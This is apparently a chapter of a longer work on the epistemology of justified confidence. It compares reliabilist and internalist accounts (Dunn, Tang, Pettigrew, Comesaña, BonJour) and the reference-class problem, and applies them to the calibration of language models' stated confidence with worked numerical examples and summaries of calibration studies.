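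This is the calibration score C extended to possible cases as well as actual ones. Dunn chooses the possible cases by varying the environment while keeping the process the same. They include cases where Jane comes at a different time, but not cases where she asks her fellow students instead. Dunn also holds fixed patterns that are not accidental, such as the laws of nature and the professor's habit of alternating, and varies accidental ones, such as Jane's place in the queue.

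The same rule applies to the hospital where 70 of 100 patients with swollen fingers had a break. If about 70% of such patients have a break in general, the method that assigns each of them a 0.7 probability of a break is reliable. If the general figure is, say, 55%, the method is unreliable, even though it was perfectly calibrated for those 100 patients. Dunn admits that the line between accidental and non-accidental patterns is vague, and whether a method counts as reliable can depend on where that line falls.

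### Confidence that fits its ground

Requiring calibration in nearby cases too rules out processes that match the base rate by luck, but not those that match it stably. If the climate is stable, a forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain, say 20%, will be calibrated in nearby cases as well. Tang objects that her confidence of 0.2 is no longer justified if she ignores data that point clearly to rain tomorrow. Those data are a defeater, new information that removes or weakens the justification for a confidence, and a process can stay calibrated without taking defeaters into account.

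Tang's solution is to look at what each confidence is based on. He takes the notion of a ground from the philosopher William Alston, for whom it means the features of the input that the believer actually takes into account. In its basic form, Tang's condition is that S, a person or system, is justified in having confidence x in a claim X if

- the confidence rests on a ground g, and
- P(X | S has g) ≈ x.

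P is an objective probability, so it does not depend on anyone's opinion. Tang understands it as a hypothetical frequency: how often claims like X would be true across many cases with a ground like g. The cases have to be hypothetical because some things happen only once. If a world has only one coin and someone tosses it once, the actual frequency of heads is 0 or 1, but a person who sees that the coin is symmetrical can be justified in having a confidence of 0.5 in heads.

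Another of Tang's examples shows why the probability has to depend on the ground. Jack says things he knows to be true 60% of the time and things he knows to be false 40% of the time. He tells us that Jill is ill, and we have no other evidence. Jill's health is already settled, so in one sense the chance that she is ill is either 0 or 1. But a confidence of 0.6 fits our evidence, because 60% of what Jack says is true. Most factual questions people ask a language model also have settled answers, and only the evidence is uncertain.

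Pettigrew's *What is justified credence?* shows that the basic condition is still too weak. An urn holds 100 balls numbered 1 to 100, and half of them are white. You draw a ball and see that it is number 73 and that it is white. If you consider only the number, you might be 0.5 confident that the ball is white. Your ground is then seeing the number, and P(white | you saw "73") = 0.5, so your confidence meets the basic condition. But it isn't justified, because you can also see that the ball is white.

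In Tang's own example, someone seems to see an elephant and is confident that one is there, ignoring a memory of having taken a drug that causes elephant hallucinations. To exclude such cases, Tang adds that S must not have a ground that includes g and further evidence and on which the probability of X is no longer close to x. This condition rules out the 0.5 for the ball, the confidence in the elephant, and the forecaster's 0.2.

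Pettigrew thinks this amendment fails in a different kind of case. Suppose a fair die has landed, and you and I are both 0.5 confident that the number is even because the die is fair. A friend who has seen the result tells you that it is 2 or 3. He tells me, in two separate remarks, that it is less than 4 and that it is greater than 1. We have the same total evidence, which still makes the probability of an even number 0.5. But I also have an intermediate ground, that the number is less than 4, on which the probability is one third. Tang's amended condition therefore makes my confidence unjustified and yours justified, which seems arbitrary.

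Pettigrew proposes two separate conditions instead. A confidence is doxastically justified if it fits the ground it rests on, and propositionally justified if it fits the most inclusive ground the person has. The 0.5 for ball 73 is doxastically but not propositionally justified. This usage is unusual, because philosophers normally take doxastic justification to be propositional justification plus proper basing. Anyone who wants that stricter notion can require the confidence to both rest on and fit the person's most inclusive ground.

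Tang also holds that a confidence is better justified the closer it is to the objective probability. If the probability of rain is 0.9, a confidence of 0.8 is better justified than 0.51, and 0.51 better than 0.2. In *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, Zhao (2022) objects that Tang's theory does not properly explain degrees of justification. Zhao argues that a person's own perspective can strengthen the justification for a confidence as well as defeat it.

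### Why Dunn and Tang agree

Pettigrew argues that the same confidences are justified under Dunn's theory, which starts from processes, and Tang's, which starts from grounds. Dunn defines only reliability and leaves open whether justification requires other virtues, so Pettigrew first adds the assumption that a confidence is justified exactly when a reliable process produces it.

A reliabilist then has to say which process produced a given confidence. We can describe the same event as "seeing", "seeing something red" or "seeing something red in good light", and each of these processes may have a different success rate. This is the generality problem, a version of the reference-class problem. Pettigrew adapts a solution by Juan Comesaña, who pointed out that every theory of justification needs some account of what a belief is based on. We can use that account to define the process as "forming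 confidence x in X on ground g".

A process described this narrowly produces only one level of confidence, x, so it is calibrated if X is true in a share x of the nearby cases in which S has g. That share is roughly what Tang means by P(X | S has g), so Dunn's test and Tang's basic condition are effectively the same.

Settled facts complicate this account. In another of Tang's examples, Ida hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809, and she becomes 0.9 confident of it. Darwin's birth year is fixed, so this one claim is true either in all the relevant cases or in none. Tang therefore also counts other claims about Darwin that Ida accepts from her teacher with the same confidence. If about 90% of those are true, her 0.9 may well be justified. Pettigrew's narrow process, taken literally, keeps X fixed. To reach the same conclusion about Ida, we have to widen the process to include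 claims similar to X, and decide which claims are similar enough.

All these theories judge credences one at a time. In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor (2026) points out that Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew all allow someone to break the rules of probability and still have fully justified credences. Beddor's paper instead measures reliability by average accuracy across similar situations.

### Why anyone should want it

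Pettigrew thinks that even if Dunn and Tang have correctly identified which confidences are justified, they have not explained why justification is worth having. People prefer justified beliefs to unjustified ones, and a theory of justification should explain that preference. A confidence could match many numbers other than the objective probability, such as the proportion of people with the same ground who have any opinion on the matter, so the theory needs to explain why matching the objective probability is better. Pettigrew calls this the Connection Problem, because the account lacks a connection between justification and something valuable.

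Dunn responds to a similar worry by saying that we often care whether a confidence is justified. A juror may want to rely on a witness only if the witness's confidence is justified, and a witness who is just 60% sure that the attacker had brown hair can be fully justified. This example is good evidence that people care about justification, but it does not explain why they should care about a match with objective probability.

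Another possible answer is that calibrated processes lead to calibrated sets of credences, which are valuable in themselves. Pettigrew rejects this answer with an example. Suppose someone has credences only in one claim and its negation. If both credences are 0.5, they are guaranteed to be calibrated. If they are 0.99 in the claim and 0.01 in its negation, they are guaranteed not to be. If calibration were what made credences valuable, the 0.5 credences would be better even when the claim is true.

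Pettigrew's own solution starts from accuracy. Credences are more valuable the closer they are to the truth, and a confidence resting on ground g is justified if no other confidence in the same claim has a noticeably higher expected accuracy given g. We calculate the expectation with objective probabilities. If p stands for P(X | S has g), the expected Brier penalty for confidence x splits in the same way as the Brier score itself, into

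(x − p)² + p(1 − p).

This is lowest when x = p, which gives Tang's basic condition again, and Pettigrew points out that the same holds for any continuous and strictly proper measure of accuracy. But there is now a reason to value matching the objective probability, since it gives the best expected accuracy available from that ground.

The formula also explains what went wrong in the bird example. Given a red patch, the lowest possible expected penalty is 0.21, which a confidence of 0.7 achieves. Given a blue patch, the lowest is 0.0475, so the timid process's expected penalty of 0.17 is 0.1225 higher than necessary. Measuring closeness to the truth therefore gives the right result, as long as we compare each confidence only with other responses to the same ground.

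Tang had considered and rejected a similar idea, on which a confidence is perfectly justified if it comes from the most accurate process available. If every physically possible process counts as available, hardly any confidence is perfectly justified, because a better process is nearly always possible. If only processes within the person's abilities count, someone who can't follow a simple inference could be perfectly justified in a poor guess. Pettigrew avoids both problems by counting only processes that start from a ground the person has. Tang considered this restriction too, but thought it would need a theory of which confidence fits which evidence, and that we could then use that theory directly. This seems right if we only want to judge whether each confidence is justified. Pettigrew's version also gives a reason to care whether it is, although that reason depends on probabilities the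 believer may have no way of knowing.

The same approach can replace Goldman's vague idea of a "reliable enough" process with a number. If a true belief is worth R, a false one is worth −W and suspending judgement is worth 0, then believing a claim is better than suspending judgement when its probability is above W/(R + W). Ghosh and colleagues' answer-or-pass test has R = 1 and W = 2, which gives its two-thirds threshold.

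### One answer from a language model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas, and it answers "1494, 90% sure". Here X is the claim that the treaty dates from 1494, and x is 0.9. As with Darwin's birth, we have to look at similar claims, such as other dates the model gives in answer to history questions.

Suppose the model answers 1,000 such questions and gets 900 right, and that its activations contain a signal of how firmly it recalls each date. The signal is strong for 800 questions, of which the model gets 784 right (98%), and weak for the other 200, of which it gets 116 right (58%).

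If the model states 90% for every date, it is calibrated on these questions. Its only ground for that confidence is that someone has asked for a date, and since P(right | date question) = 0.9, each answer meets Tang's basic condition. But suppose the signal for Tordesillas was weak. If the signal counts among the model's available grounds, its most inclusive ground supports only 58%, and its 90% is like the 0.5 for the white ball. A model that based its confidence on the signal would state 58% here and 98% for a firmly recalled date.

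To judge the answer about Tordesillas, we would therefore need to know what the 90% was based on. It could be the recall signal, the type of question, or a habit of saying "90%" whatever the question. We would need to know what other information the model had, and whether information it did not use counts as a ground. For a person, the colour of a ball in plain view clearly counts. It is less clear whether a signal counts if a researcher's probe can find it but the model may be unable to use it when stating its confidence. We would also need to decide which other answers are similar enough to compare, and find out how many of them are right, including under conditions that nobody has tested.

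The last of these is easier with a model than with Ida. Researchers can give the same model thousands of questions, change the wording, and start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. They can't rerun Ida's biology lessons. But more data won't show which questions belong together or what the 90% was based on.

### What this adds to calibration

We can check calibration by comparing a list of numbers with a list of outcomes, without knowing where the numbers came from. To apply Tang's condition, we also need to know the ground of each number. If the confidence must fit the most inclusive ground as well, a forecaster with better evidence can't justifiably copy the base rate, even if doing so would keep her calibrated indefinitely.

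The confidence also has to be based on the ground that supports it. Halim's memory of similar days supports a confidence of 0.9, but he ignores it and relies on his liking for the sun. His record could still be identical to Aafira's. However, as Pettigrew describes processes, Aafira's starts from the memory and Halim's from the liking, so we have to test them separately.

Finally, the match has to hold in nearby cases, which is why Jane's perfect record with the professor isn't enough. A model's score on a single benchmark could have the same problem. If a model gives 90% confidence on every question and happens to get 90% of them right, it may still be poorly calibrated on a slightly harder set.

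How much this last requirement adds depends on which cases count as "nearby". Suppose Halim lives in a town where nine days in ten are sunny, and knows nothing else about the weather. If we count only days in that town, P(sunny tomorrow | Halim likes the sun) = 0.9, and his wishful confidence meets the requirement. If we also count cases where he lives somewhere rainier, it fails, because he would be just as confident there. Most people would want it to fail, but Dunn and Tang give no complete rule for whether the rainier towns count.

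## The reference-class problem: reliable over which cases?

Halim's wishful forecasts are well calibrated on days in his sunny town, but badly calibrated if we add rainier places. The English logician John Venn described this kind of difficulty in 1876, pointing out that every individual thing has indefinitely many properties and therefore belongs to indefinitely many classes. He asked how likely it was that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs both to the class of fifty-year-old Englishmen and to the class of people with consumption, and the second class gives a lower number.

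The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named the problem. He wrote that to find the probability of a single event, we first have to place it in a reference class, and different classes give different probabilities.

### The same problem for processes

Reliabilists face a version of the reference-class problem called the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gave it its best-known form. In the paper's example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and believes that there is a maple near the house. Her belief is clearly justified, so a reliabilist has to say that the process behind it was reliable. But that process was a one-time chain of events in her eyes and brain. Only a repeatable type of process can have a success rate, and this chain of events belongs to countless types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight,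 of classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. The last type includes Smith's case because a window pane is a solid obstruction, but it sounds very unreliable.

Until reliabilists say which type of belief-forming process matters, their theory has no consequences for any particular belief. Conee and Feldman compare it to the claim that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, made by someone who decides which features are suitable only after seeing which horse won. They say a solution must follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts, and remain reliabilist. The last condition rules out defining a type as "belief based on adequate evidence", since the quality of the evidence would then determine whether a belief is justified, rather than the reliability of the process.

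They doubt that anything meets all three. Everyday types are too broad, since a hasty glance is enough to know that there is a tree in the yard but not how many leaves it has. Scientific types don't single out one process either, because what happened in Smith's head was at once electrochemical, perceptual and visual.

### One rare answer without a source

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions, each with a confidence of 0.9, and gets 900 right. It gets 760 of 800 right on common topics and 140 of 200 right on rare ones. For half of the rare questions, it has a source, such as a web page, in its context, and it gets 90 of 100 right. For the other half, it has no source and gets 50 of 100 right. A source makes no difference on common topics, where the model gets 380 of 400 right with one and 380 of 400 right without.

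The model now answers one more question, again with a confidence of 0.9. The topic is rare and there is no source. How reliable is this answer?

| Reference class | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Answers without a source | 500 | 430 | 86% |
| Answers on rare topics | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Rare topic and no source | 100 | 50 | 50% |

All four rows are correct, and the new answer belongs in each of them, but the choice of row matters when a user has to act on the answer. Under Ghosh and colleagues' answer-or-pass rule, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. A user who relies on any of the top three rows will accept the answer. Yet accepting 100 answers of the kind in the bottom row would earn 50 points for the right ones and lose 100 for the wrong ones.

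Most people will feel that 50% is the figure to use here, but it is harder to give a reason that also works for other cases.

### Rules for choosing the class

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. In the example, that gives 50%, but only because we had no data on narrower classes. Suppose that 40 of the 100 rare, unsourced questions asked for a date, and the model got 28 of them right (70%). Another 30 were in Portuguese, and it got 9 right (30%). No question was in both groups. If the new question asks for a date in Portuguese, we have two narrower classes to choose from, and neither contains the other. Using everything we know about the question doesn't solve this either. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) point out that if we want to estimate the chance that a woman called Alice will die within a year, a class of people who match her in every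 known respect would be too small to learn anything from.

The advice is also hard to reconcile with reliabilism. On that view, reliability is a fact about the process whether or not anyone knows it, so collecting more data shouldn't change it.

Statistical relevance does better in that respect, because it depends on the facts and not on our records of them. We keep dividing a class until no further division changes the share of true claims. Dividing all the answers by topic changes the share, and so does dividing answers on rare topics by source. Dividing answers on common topics by source does not, so an answer on a common topic stays in the class of 800. James Beebe based a solution to the generality problem on this method in 2004, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008, revised 2021) describes. He starts with everything produced by the same information-processing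 procedure, then takes the broadest subclass that contains the belief in question and that no statistically relevant division can split further.

Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson replied in 2013 that this either fails to pick out a unique type or makes reliability equivalent to truth. In the last row of the table, something presumably distinguishes the 50 right answers from the 50 wrong ones, such as whether the model's training text had the fact right. That difference is statistically relevant, so we should divide the class by it, which separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Every true answer then comes from a perfectly reliable process and every false one from a perfectly unreliable one. To avoid this, we would have to limit which features may divide a class, and choosing that limit raises the original problem again.

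Jack Lyons has proposed such a limit. He counts the full procedure behind a belief together with the psychological variables that affect it in a lawlike way, such as the lighting when someone identifies an object by sight. A source in the model's context might be a comparable variable. Erik Olsson suggests using the types that ordinary people naturally name, and experiments by Martin Jönsson found that people largely agree on how a character in a film clip came to believe something. But people would probably say that the model in our example "answered from memory". That groups its answer with all the answers without a source, at 86%, which is a poor guide for this user.

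### Letting the ground fix the process

Comesaña (2006), in *A well-founded solution to the generality problem*, offers a way to choose the type without looking at success rates. Comesaña defines the type as "believing X on ground g", using the account of basing that every theory needs anyway. *What is justified credence?* extends this idea to confidence.

On this view, we can't tell from the table alone how reliable the new answer is. If the model's 0.9 confidence is based only on the question being factual, the relevant class is all 1,000 answers and the confidence fits its ground. If it is based on the topic being rare and the source missing, the relevant class is the last row and the confidence is far too high. The awkward result is that a model can get a more favorable class by ignoring the missing source. We can remove this advantage by also requiring the confidence to fit the most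 inclusive ground, provided we can say which information the model has.

The other half of the formula still poses a problem. When X is a settled fact, such as Darwin's birth year, we have to count similar claims, and the ground doesn't determine which claims are similar enough. Comesaña's proposal narrows the choice of class a good deal, but I don't think it eliminates that choice.

*Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015) rejects the proposal, arguing that it fails to solve the problem and gives reliabilism new wrong verdicts. The paper also argues that evidentialism, the view that justification depends on one's evidence, faces no comparable problem. Bishop (2010), by contrast, argues that non-reliabilists face the problem too. On any plausible theory, he argues, people can justify a belief by pointing out that they reached it through reliable reasoning, and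 they must then explain why that description of their reasoning is the relevant one. A user who says "I believe it because this model is right nine times in ten" must give the same kind of explanation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a more relaxed reply from Goldman. Henry watches Geraldine sink over 80% of her basketball shots and concludes that she has a reliable technique, though he couldn't specify it. His conclusion seems right as long as she keeps shooting in much the same way. It is less helpful for predicting a shot from an unfamiliar spot, which is what the rare question is like for the model.

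### Why a different theory of probability does not help

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference-class problem arises for other interpretations of probability as well as for frequentism. The classical theory divides the number of favourable possibilities by the total number, and the result depends on how we distinguish the possibilities. Propensity theories attribute to an experimental set-up a tendency to produce an outcome, but a single trial is an instance of many set-ups. Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief, can avoid the problem by allowing almost any opinion, but Hájek objects that this leaves it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. If they instead require opinions to follow frequencies or experts, they have to say which frequencies or which experts.

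Hájek's own suggestion is to treat conditional probability as basic. Our answer then has no unconditional probability of being right, only a probability given that it is one of the model's answers, another given that its topic is rare, and so on, so the four rows of the table no longer conflict. He accepts that this dissolves only the metaphysical problem, and that we still need to know which of these probabilities to act on.

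### Calibration in many groups at once

Computer scientists have developed a method that does not require choosing a single class. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, wanted to protect people from models that are calibrated overall but systematically wrong about some subgroup. Their remedy is to draw up a large collection of groups, which may overlap, and require calibration in all of them. For every group G and every confidence level v, the model has to satisfy

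|P(true | the claim is in G and has confidence v) − v| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. Ordinary calibration is the special case with one group that contains everything.

To see how the method works, take the invented model and four groups: common, rare, sourced and unsourced.

1. Every answer starts at 0.9. Common answers are right 95% of the time, so we raise them to 0.95. Rare ones are right 70% of the time, so we lower them to 0.7.
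2. We check the sourced and unsourced answers at each of the new levels. At 0.95 both are right 95% of the time and stay where they are. At 0.7 the sourced ones are right 90% of the time and go up to 0.9, while the unsourced ones are right half the time and go down to 0.5.
3. We check every group at every level again, find no mismatch, and stop.

The Brier score drops from 0.09 to 0.08 after step 1 and to 0.072 after step 2. Each correction lowers it, and it can't go below zero, so the process always ends. Nobody had to list "rare and unsourced" as a group, because after step 1 the rare answers could be identified by their confidence level. But if all four groups had been right 90% of the time, the original 0.9 would have passed every check, even if the model did badly on some combination of them.

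The method works only for groups that someone can describe and find enough examples of. *calibration for everyone and every decision maybe* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, gives the example of groups that a decision tree of limited depth can pick out. The number of groups is less of an obstacle, since the data required grows only with the logarithm of that number.

A group-calibrated score has no fixed meaning for an individual. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) criticizes the common assumption that such a score, when used to rate a person's risk, "means the same thing" whichever group the person comes from. People belong to many groups, and calibration within some of them can't guarantee that a score means the same thing across all of them.

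The question that asks for a date in Portuguese has the same problem. Suppose we add dates and Portuguese to the list of groups. If we correct the dates first, we raise the confidence from 0.5 to 0.7 for rare, unsourced answers that give a date, then lower it to 0.3 for the Portuguese ones still at 0.5. The new answer, which belongs to both groups, gets 0.7, but it would get 0.3 if we corrected the Portuguese ones first. Once we have also adjusted the 30 answers in neither group, both versions pass every check that the data allow.

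### Roth and Tolbert's solution at scale

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, accept that statistics can't settle such a case. Their claim concerns models that make predictions about many cases. One might fear that the arbitrariness of each prediction adds up, so that two models could fit the evidence equally well and still disagree about a large part of the population. They show that anyone with enough data can rule this out, using the disagreement itself as a reference class:

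1. Collect the cases where the two models differ by at least ε, and separate those where model A gives the higher number from those where model B does. Keep the larger set.
2. In that set the models' average predictions differ by at least ε, so at least one of them is off by ε/2 or more from the share of claims that are true.
3. Shift that model's predictions in the set to match the facts, which lowers its Brier score.
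4. Repeat until the models differ by ε or more in fewer than a share ε of all cases.

Suppose A's predictions average 0.8 in the set, B's average 0.6, and 62% of the claims turn out to be true. A's predictions are then too high by 0.18 on average. Lowering each by that amount reduces A's average squared error on the set by 0.18², or about 0.03. As before, such corrections can't continue forever because the Brier score can't fall below zero.

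Roth and Tolbert estimate that bringing the predictions of two fairly accurate models within 0.05 of each other in 95% of cases takes around 800 rounds and 34,000 cases with known outcomes, ignoring constant factors. The number of cases needed does not grow with the number of facts recorded about each one.

The result assumes that the cases with known outcomes are an independent sample from the population the models will be used on. If users start asking about other things, the result no longer applies. It can also stop applying over time, because even a well-specified process can have different success rates in different periods. Weather forecasts, for example, are more reliable than they were twenty years ago. The result also allows disagreement in a small share of cases, and questions asking for a date in Portuguese may well be among them.

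A more serious limitation for our purposes is that two models can agree without either having drawn the right distinctions. If both give 0.9 to every answer in the invented example, Roth and Tolbert's procedure has nothing to reconcile, and the rare, unsourced answers stay at 0.9 unless someone thinks to check them separately. The procedure does solve the problem for a developer choosing between two ways of scoring confidence, because it improves both and removes most of the need to choose. It is much less useful to a reliabilist who wants to know whether the confidence in one particular answer is justified.

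### Hard questions and easy ones

Whether a real model's confidence looks calibrated depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, to state their confidence on six sets of questions. They preregistered their analysis. Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate.

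That average combines opposite errors. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got only 58.6% right. They were also overconfident when judging whether ready-made answers were true. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. Michael and colleagues made this comparison between tests after the fact, and the tests differ in more than difficulty.

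LifeEval is a test in which only the difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. The task is close to Venn's question about John Smith, but LifeEval avoids his problem by stipulating that sex and minimum age, the only facts given, define the reference class.

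For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, when the correct figure was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, it was 80.5%, when the correct figure was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but not by enough. Psychologists have found the same "hard-easy effect" in people. A common explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds less to difficulty than accuracy does.

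A tester could exploit this without changing the models. If about 32% of the questions were one-year and 68% were twenty-year, average confidence and average accuracy would both be 66%, and the overconfidence would seem to have disappeared. The same models would look badly overconfident if tested only on one-year questions.

The effect was much weaker in the five models marketed as reasoning models. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the correct probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six, and their average calibration error was 0.037, compared with 0.150. All 11 models are well behind the current generation, so newer ones may do even better. LifeEval also makes calibration unusually easy in one respect, because the question itself shows how hard it is, whereas a model asked about an obscure treaty has to estimate the difficulty itself.

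### Near the training data and far from it

Developers can train a model to predict how likely it is to be right, and here too the result depends on the questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained 10 small open models this way on five multiple-choice datasets: one in medicine, and a 4-option and a 10-option version each for science and arithmetic. Before answering, and without reasoning, each model, with a probe added, had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option. The test questions came from topics left out of the training.

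Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04), while after training, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73. These figures come from different ways of measuring confidence, but the improvement held for every model and dataset.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was tracking. It could have been accuracy, as intended, or consistency, which is how strongly the model favours one option, whether or not that option is right. If a model gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the three others, its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.88.

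In arithmetic, where the test topics were close to the training topics, confidence followed accuracy. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the test topics were more distant, its confidence correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. It was far too confident on many questions where it consistently picked the same wrong option.

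Subject matter doesn't seem to be the reason, since the confidence of models trained on arithmetic switched to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from its nearest neighbours in the training data, the closer confidence came to consistency rather than accuracy, although the relationship was loose (a correlation of 0.49). Confidence also began tracking consistency earlier in training.

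This is a concrete case of the generality problem. The single label "confidence from the trained probe" seems to cover two ways of estimating, and a test on familiar questions mostly measures the one that doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The confidence is still somewhat useful far from the training data, because a competent model that strongly favours an option is usually right, but it misses the model's confident mistakes there. The experiment doesn't show how far this holds for larger models, free-form answers, or models that reason before answering.

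Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be fundamentally unable to detect some of its own errors. It can learn a falsehood from its training text as firmly as a truth, and both may then produce the same internal signal. Training can teach it where it tends to go wrong on familiar topics, but on other topics it has only its own beliefs to rely on.

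## The internalist account: reasons the system can reach

A model that has learned a falsehood as firmly as a truth may have equally good reasons for both. Internalists conclude that equal confidence in the two is equally justified, however reliable the processes that produced it. They disagree about what it takes to have a reason.

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, who pressed the generality problem against reliabilism, defend evidentialism. By their 1985 definition, an attitude towards a claim is justified if it fits the evidence the person has at the time. This covers degrees of confidence as well as beliefs, as Comesaña notes in *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?*. Laurence BonJour asks for more. In a definition that Feldman and Conee (2001) quote in *Internalism Defended*, he says that internalists require everything that justifies a belief to be "cognitively accessible" to the person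 who holds it. Applied to confidence, the two views are:

- **Evidentialism:** S is justified in having confidence x in a claim X if and only if x fits the evidence S has at the time.
- **The access view:** S is justified in having confidence x in X only if S can grasp reasons for thinking that X is about that likely.

In an example from Feldman and Conee, an expert and a novice get the same good look at a woodpecker, and both are 0.95 confident that it is one. Feldman and Conee hold that only the expert is justified, because only she knows what woodpeckers look like. BonJour can agree, but his access view differs from their evidentialism about someone who has evidence for a claim and can't see that it supports the claim. The access view counts this person as unjustified, while evidentialism allows that having the evidence may be enough.

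Conee and Feldman call a justified attitude "well-founded" if it is based on evidence it fits and the person has no wider body of evidence it doesn't fit. Tang's amended condition has almost the same structure, but for Tang a confidence fits its ground if it matches how often claims with that kind of ground are true. For an evidentialist, it has to match how strongly the evidence supports the claim.

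### Norman and Truetemp

*Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) describes the three clairvoyants with whom BonJour begins his case against reliabilism. Samantha, Casper and Maud each correctly believe, through a reliable power, that the President is in New York. But Samantha has evidence that the President is elsewhere, Casper has tested his power and failed to confirm it, and Maud's friends have given her extensive evidence that no such power exists. Reliabilists can handle all three cases by saying that a defeater removes the justification.

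Norman is the harder case. He has no evidence for or against clairvoyance, his own power or the President's whereabouts. One day he simply finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. The argument runs:

1. If reliabilism is true, a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produces it and the believer has no defeater.
2. A reliable process produced Norman's belief, and he has no defeater.
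3. Norman's belief is not justified.
4. So reliabilism is false.

The same argument works against Dunn and Tang if Norman is 0.95 confident and his clairvoyance is right 95% of the time. BonJour supports the third premise by imagining a bet. Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and he has to stake money on either that belief or his clairvoyant belief about the President. BonJour thinks he should bet on the belief about the Attorney General. Suppose ordinary evidence of this kind is right 90% of the time. Someone who knew both success rates would bet on the belief about the President, but Norman doesn't know them, and it would be odd for him to trust a bare hunch over ordinary evidence.

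Keith Lehrer's 1990 example, quoted in *Mr. True-Temp* (2006), replaces clairvoyance with a machine. A surgeon implants a tiny thermometer in Mr. Truetemp's head, which gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp has no idea it is there and never checks any other thermometer. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer argues that Truetemp's belief is true and comes from a reliable process, but that he doesn't know the temperature because he has no idea whether his thought is correct. So truth and reliability together are not enough for knowledge. This becomes an argument about justification only if we add that justification is what Truetemp lacks.

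Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people were less willing to say that Truetemp knows if they had just read a clear case of knowledge. This instability is a reason not to rely much on the Truetemp case alone.

The best reply to the Norman argument is to deny the second premise. Goldman suggested in 1986 that Norman's belief has some initial justification that a defeater removes. An ordinary adult knows that an opinion about a faraway stranger is usually wrong if it has no apparent source. This knowledge is the defeater, because it should have made Norman suspicious. It also explains why our reaction changes when clairvoyance is normal. Goldman later described aliens who detect "clairvoyance waves" as we detect light, and thought their beliefs could be justified.

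A reliabilist can respond to the Truetemp case with a condition proposed by Jack Lyons and described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reliabilism. Under this condition, a belief that isn't inferred from others is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints. Truetemp's secret implant didn't develop that way, so his beliefs about the temperature are unjustified, as expected. But the condition makes justification depend on a history that Truetemp can't detect, so it won't satisfy anyone who thought his beliefs were unjustified because of his ignorance.

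Other cases favour the reliabilist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes one by Amia Srinivasan. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist. She is right, and her belief is a response to subtle cues that she picked up unconsciously and can't identify. Srinivasan thinks that Nour's belief is justified and counts as knowledge. An internalist can answer that Nour, unlike Norman, has a lifetime of evidence that her impressions of people are often right.

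### A calibrated model with nothing to go on

Suppose a developer uses a database of river lengths to train a small add-on for a chatbot. When a user asks which of two minor rivers is longer, the add-on makes the chatbot favour one name and sets its confidence at 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. Answers at these levels are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and the same would hold in nearby cases. The rest of the chatbot contains no information about the rivers, the add-on or its own track record.

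The chatbot's confidence is perfectly calibrated and has some refinement. On Dunn's test, the process is fully reliable. But if the chatbot is 0.9 confident that the first river is longer, nothing available to it supports 0.9 over 0.5, or the first river over the second. Its confidence is therefore unjustified on both internalist views.

Tang could reply that the add-on's signal is not a ground, because the chatbot doesn't take it into account. Suppose instead that the chatbot does register the signal, as a strength from 1 to 10, but still has no information about what the strength means. Comesaña has a similar example. You see that a leaf has a certain shape, and the objective probability that a leaf of that shape comes from an oak is n. You know nothing about oaks, but you happen to be confident to degree n that this is an oak leaf. Comesaña argues that your confidence is unjustified even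 if you base it on the shape, because it matches the objective probability only by luck.

The developer built the chatbot's match to last, so from the developer's point of view it isn't luck. A reliabilist can fairly say that this makes the chatbot better off than the person with the leaf. But the chatbot still has no reason to treat a strength of 9 as 90% rather than 60%.

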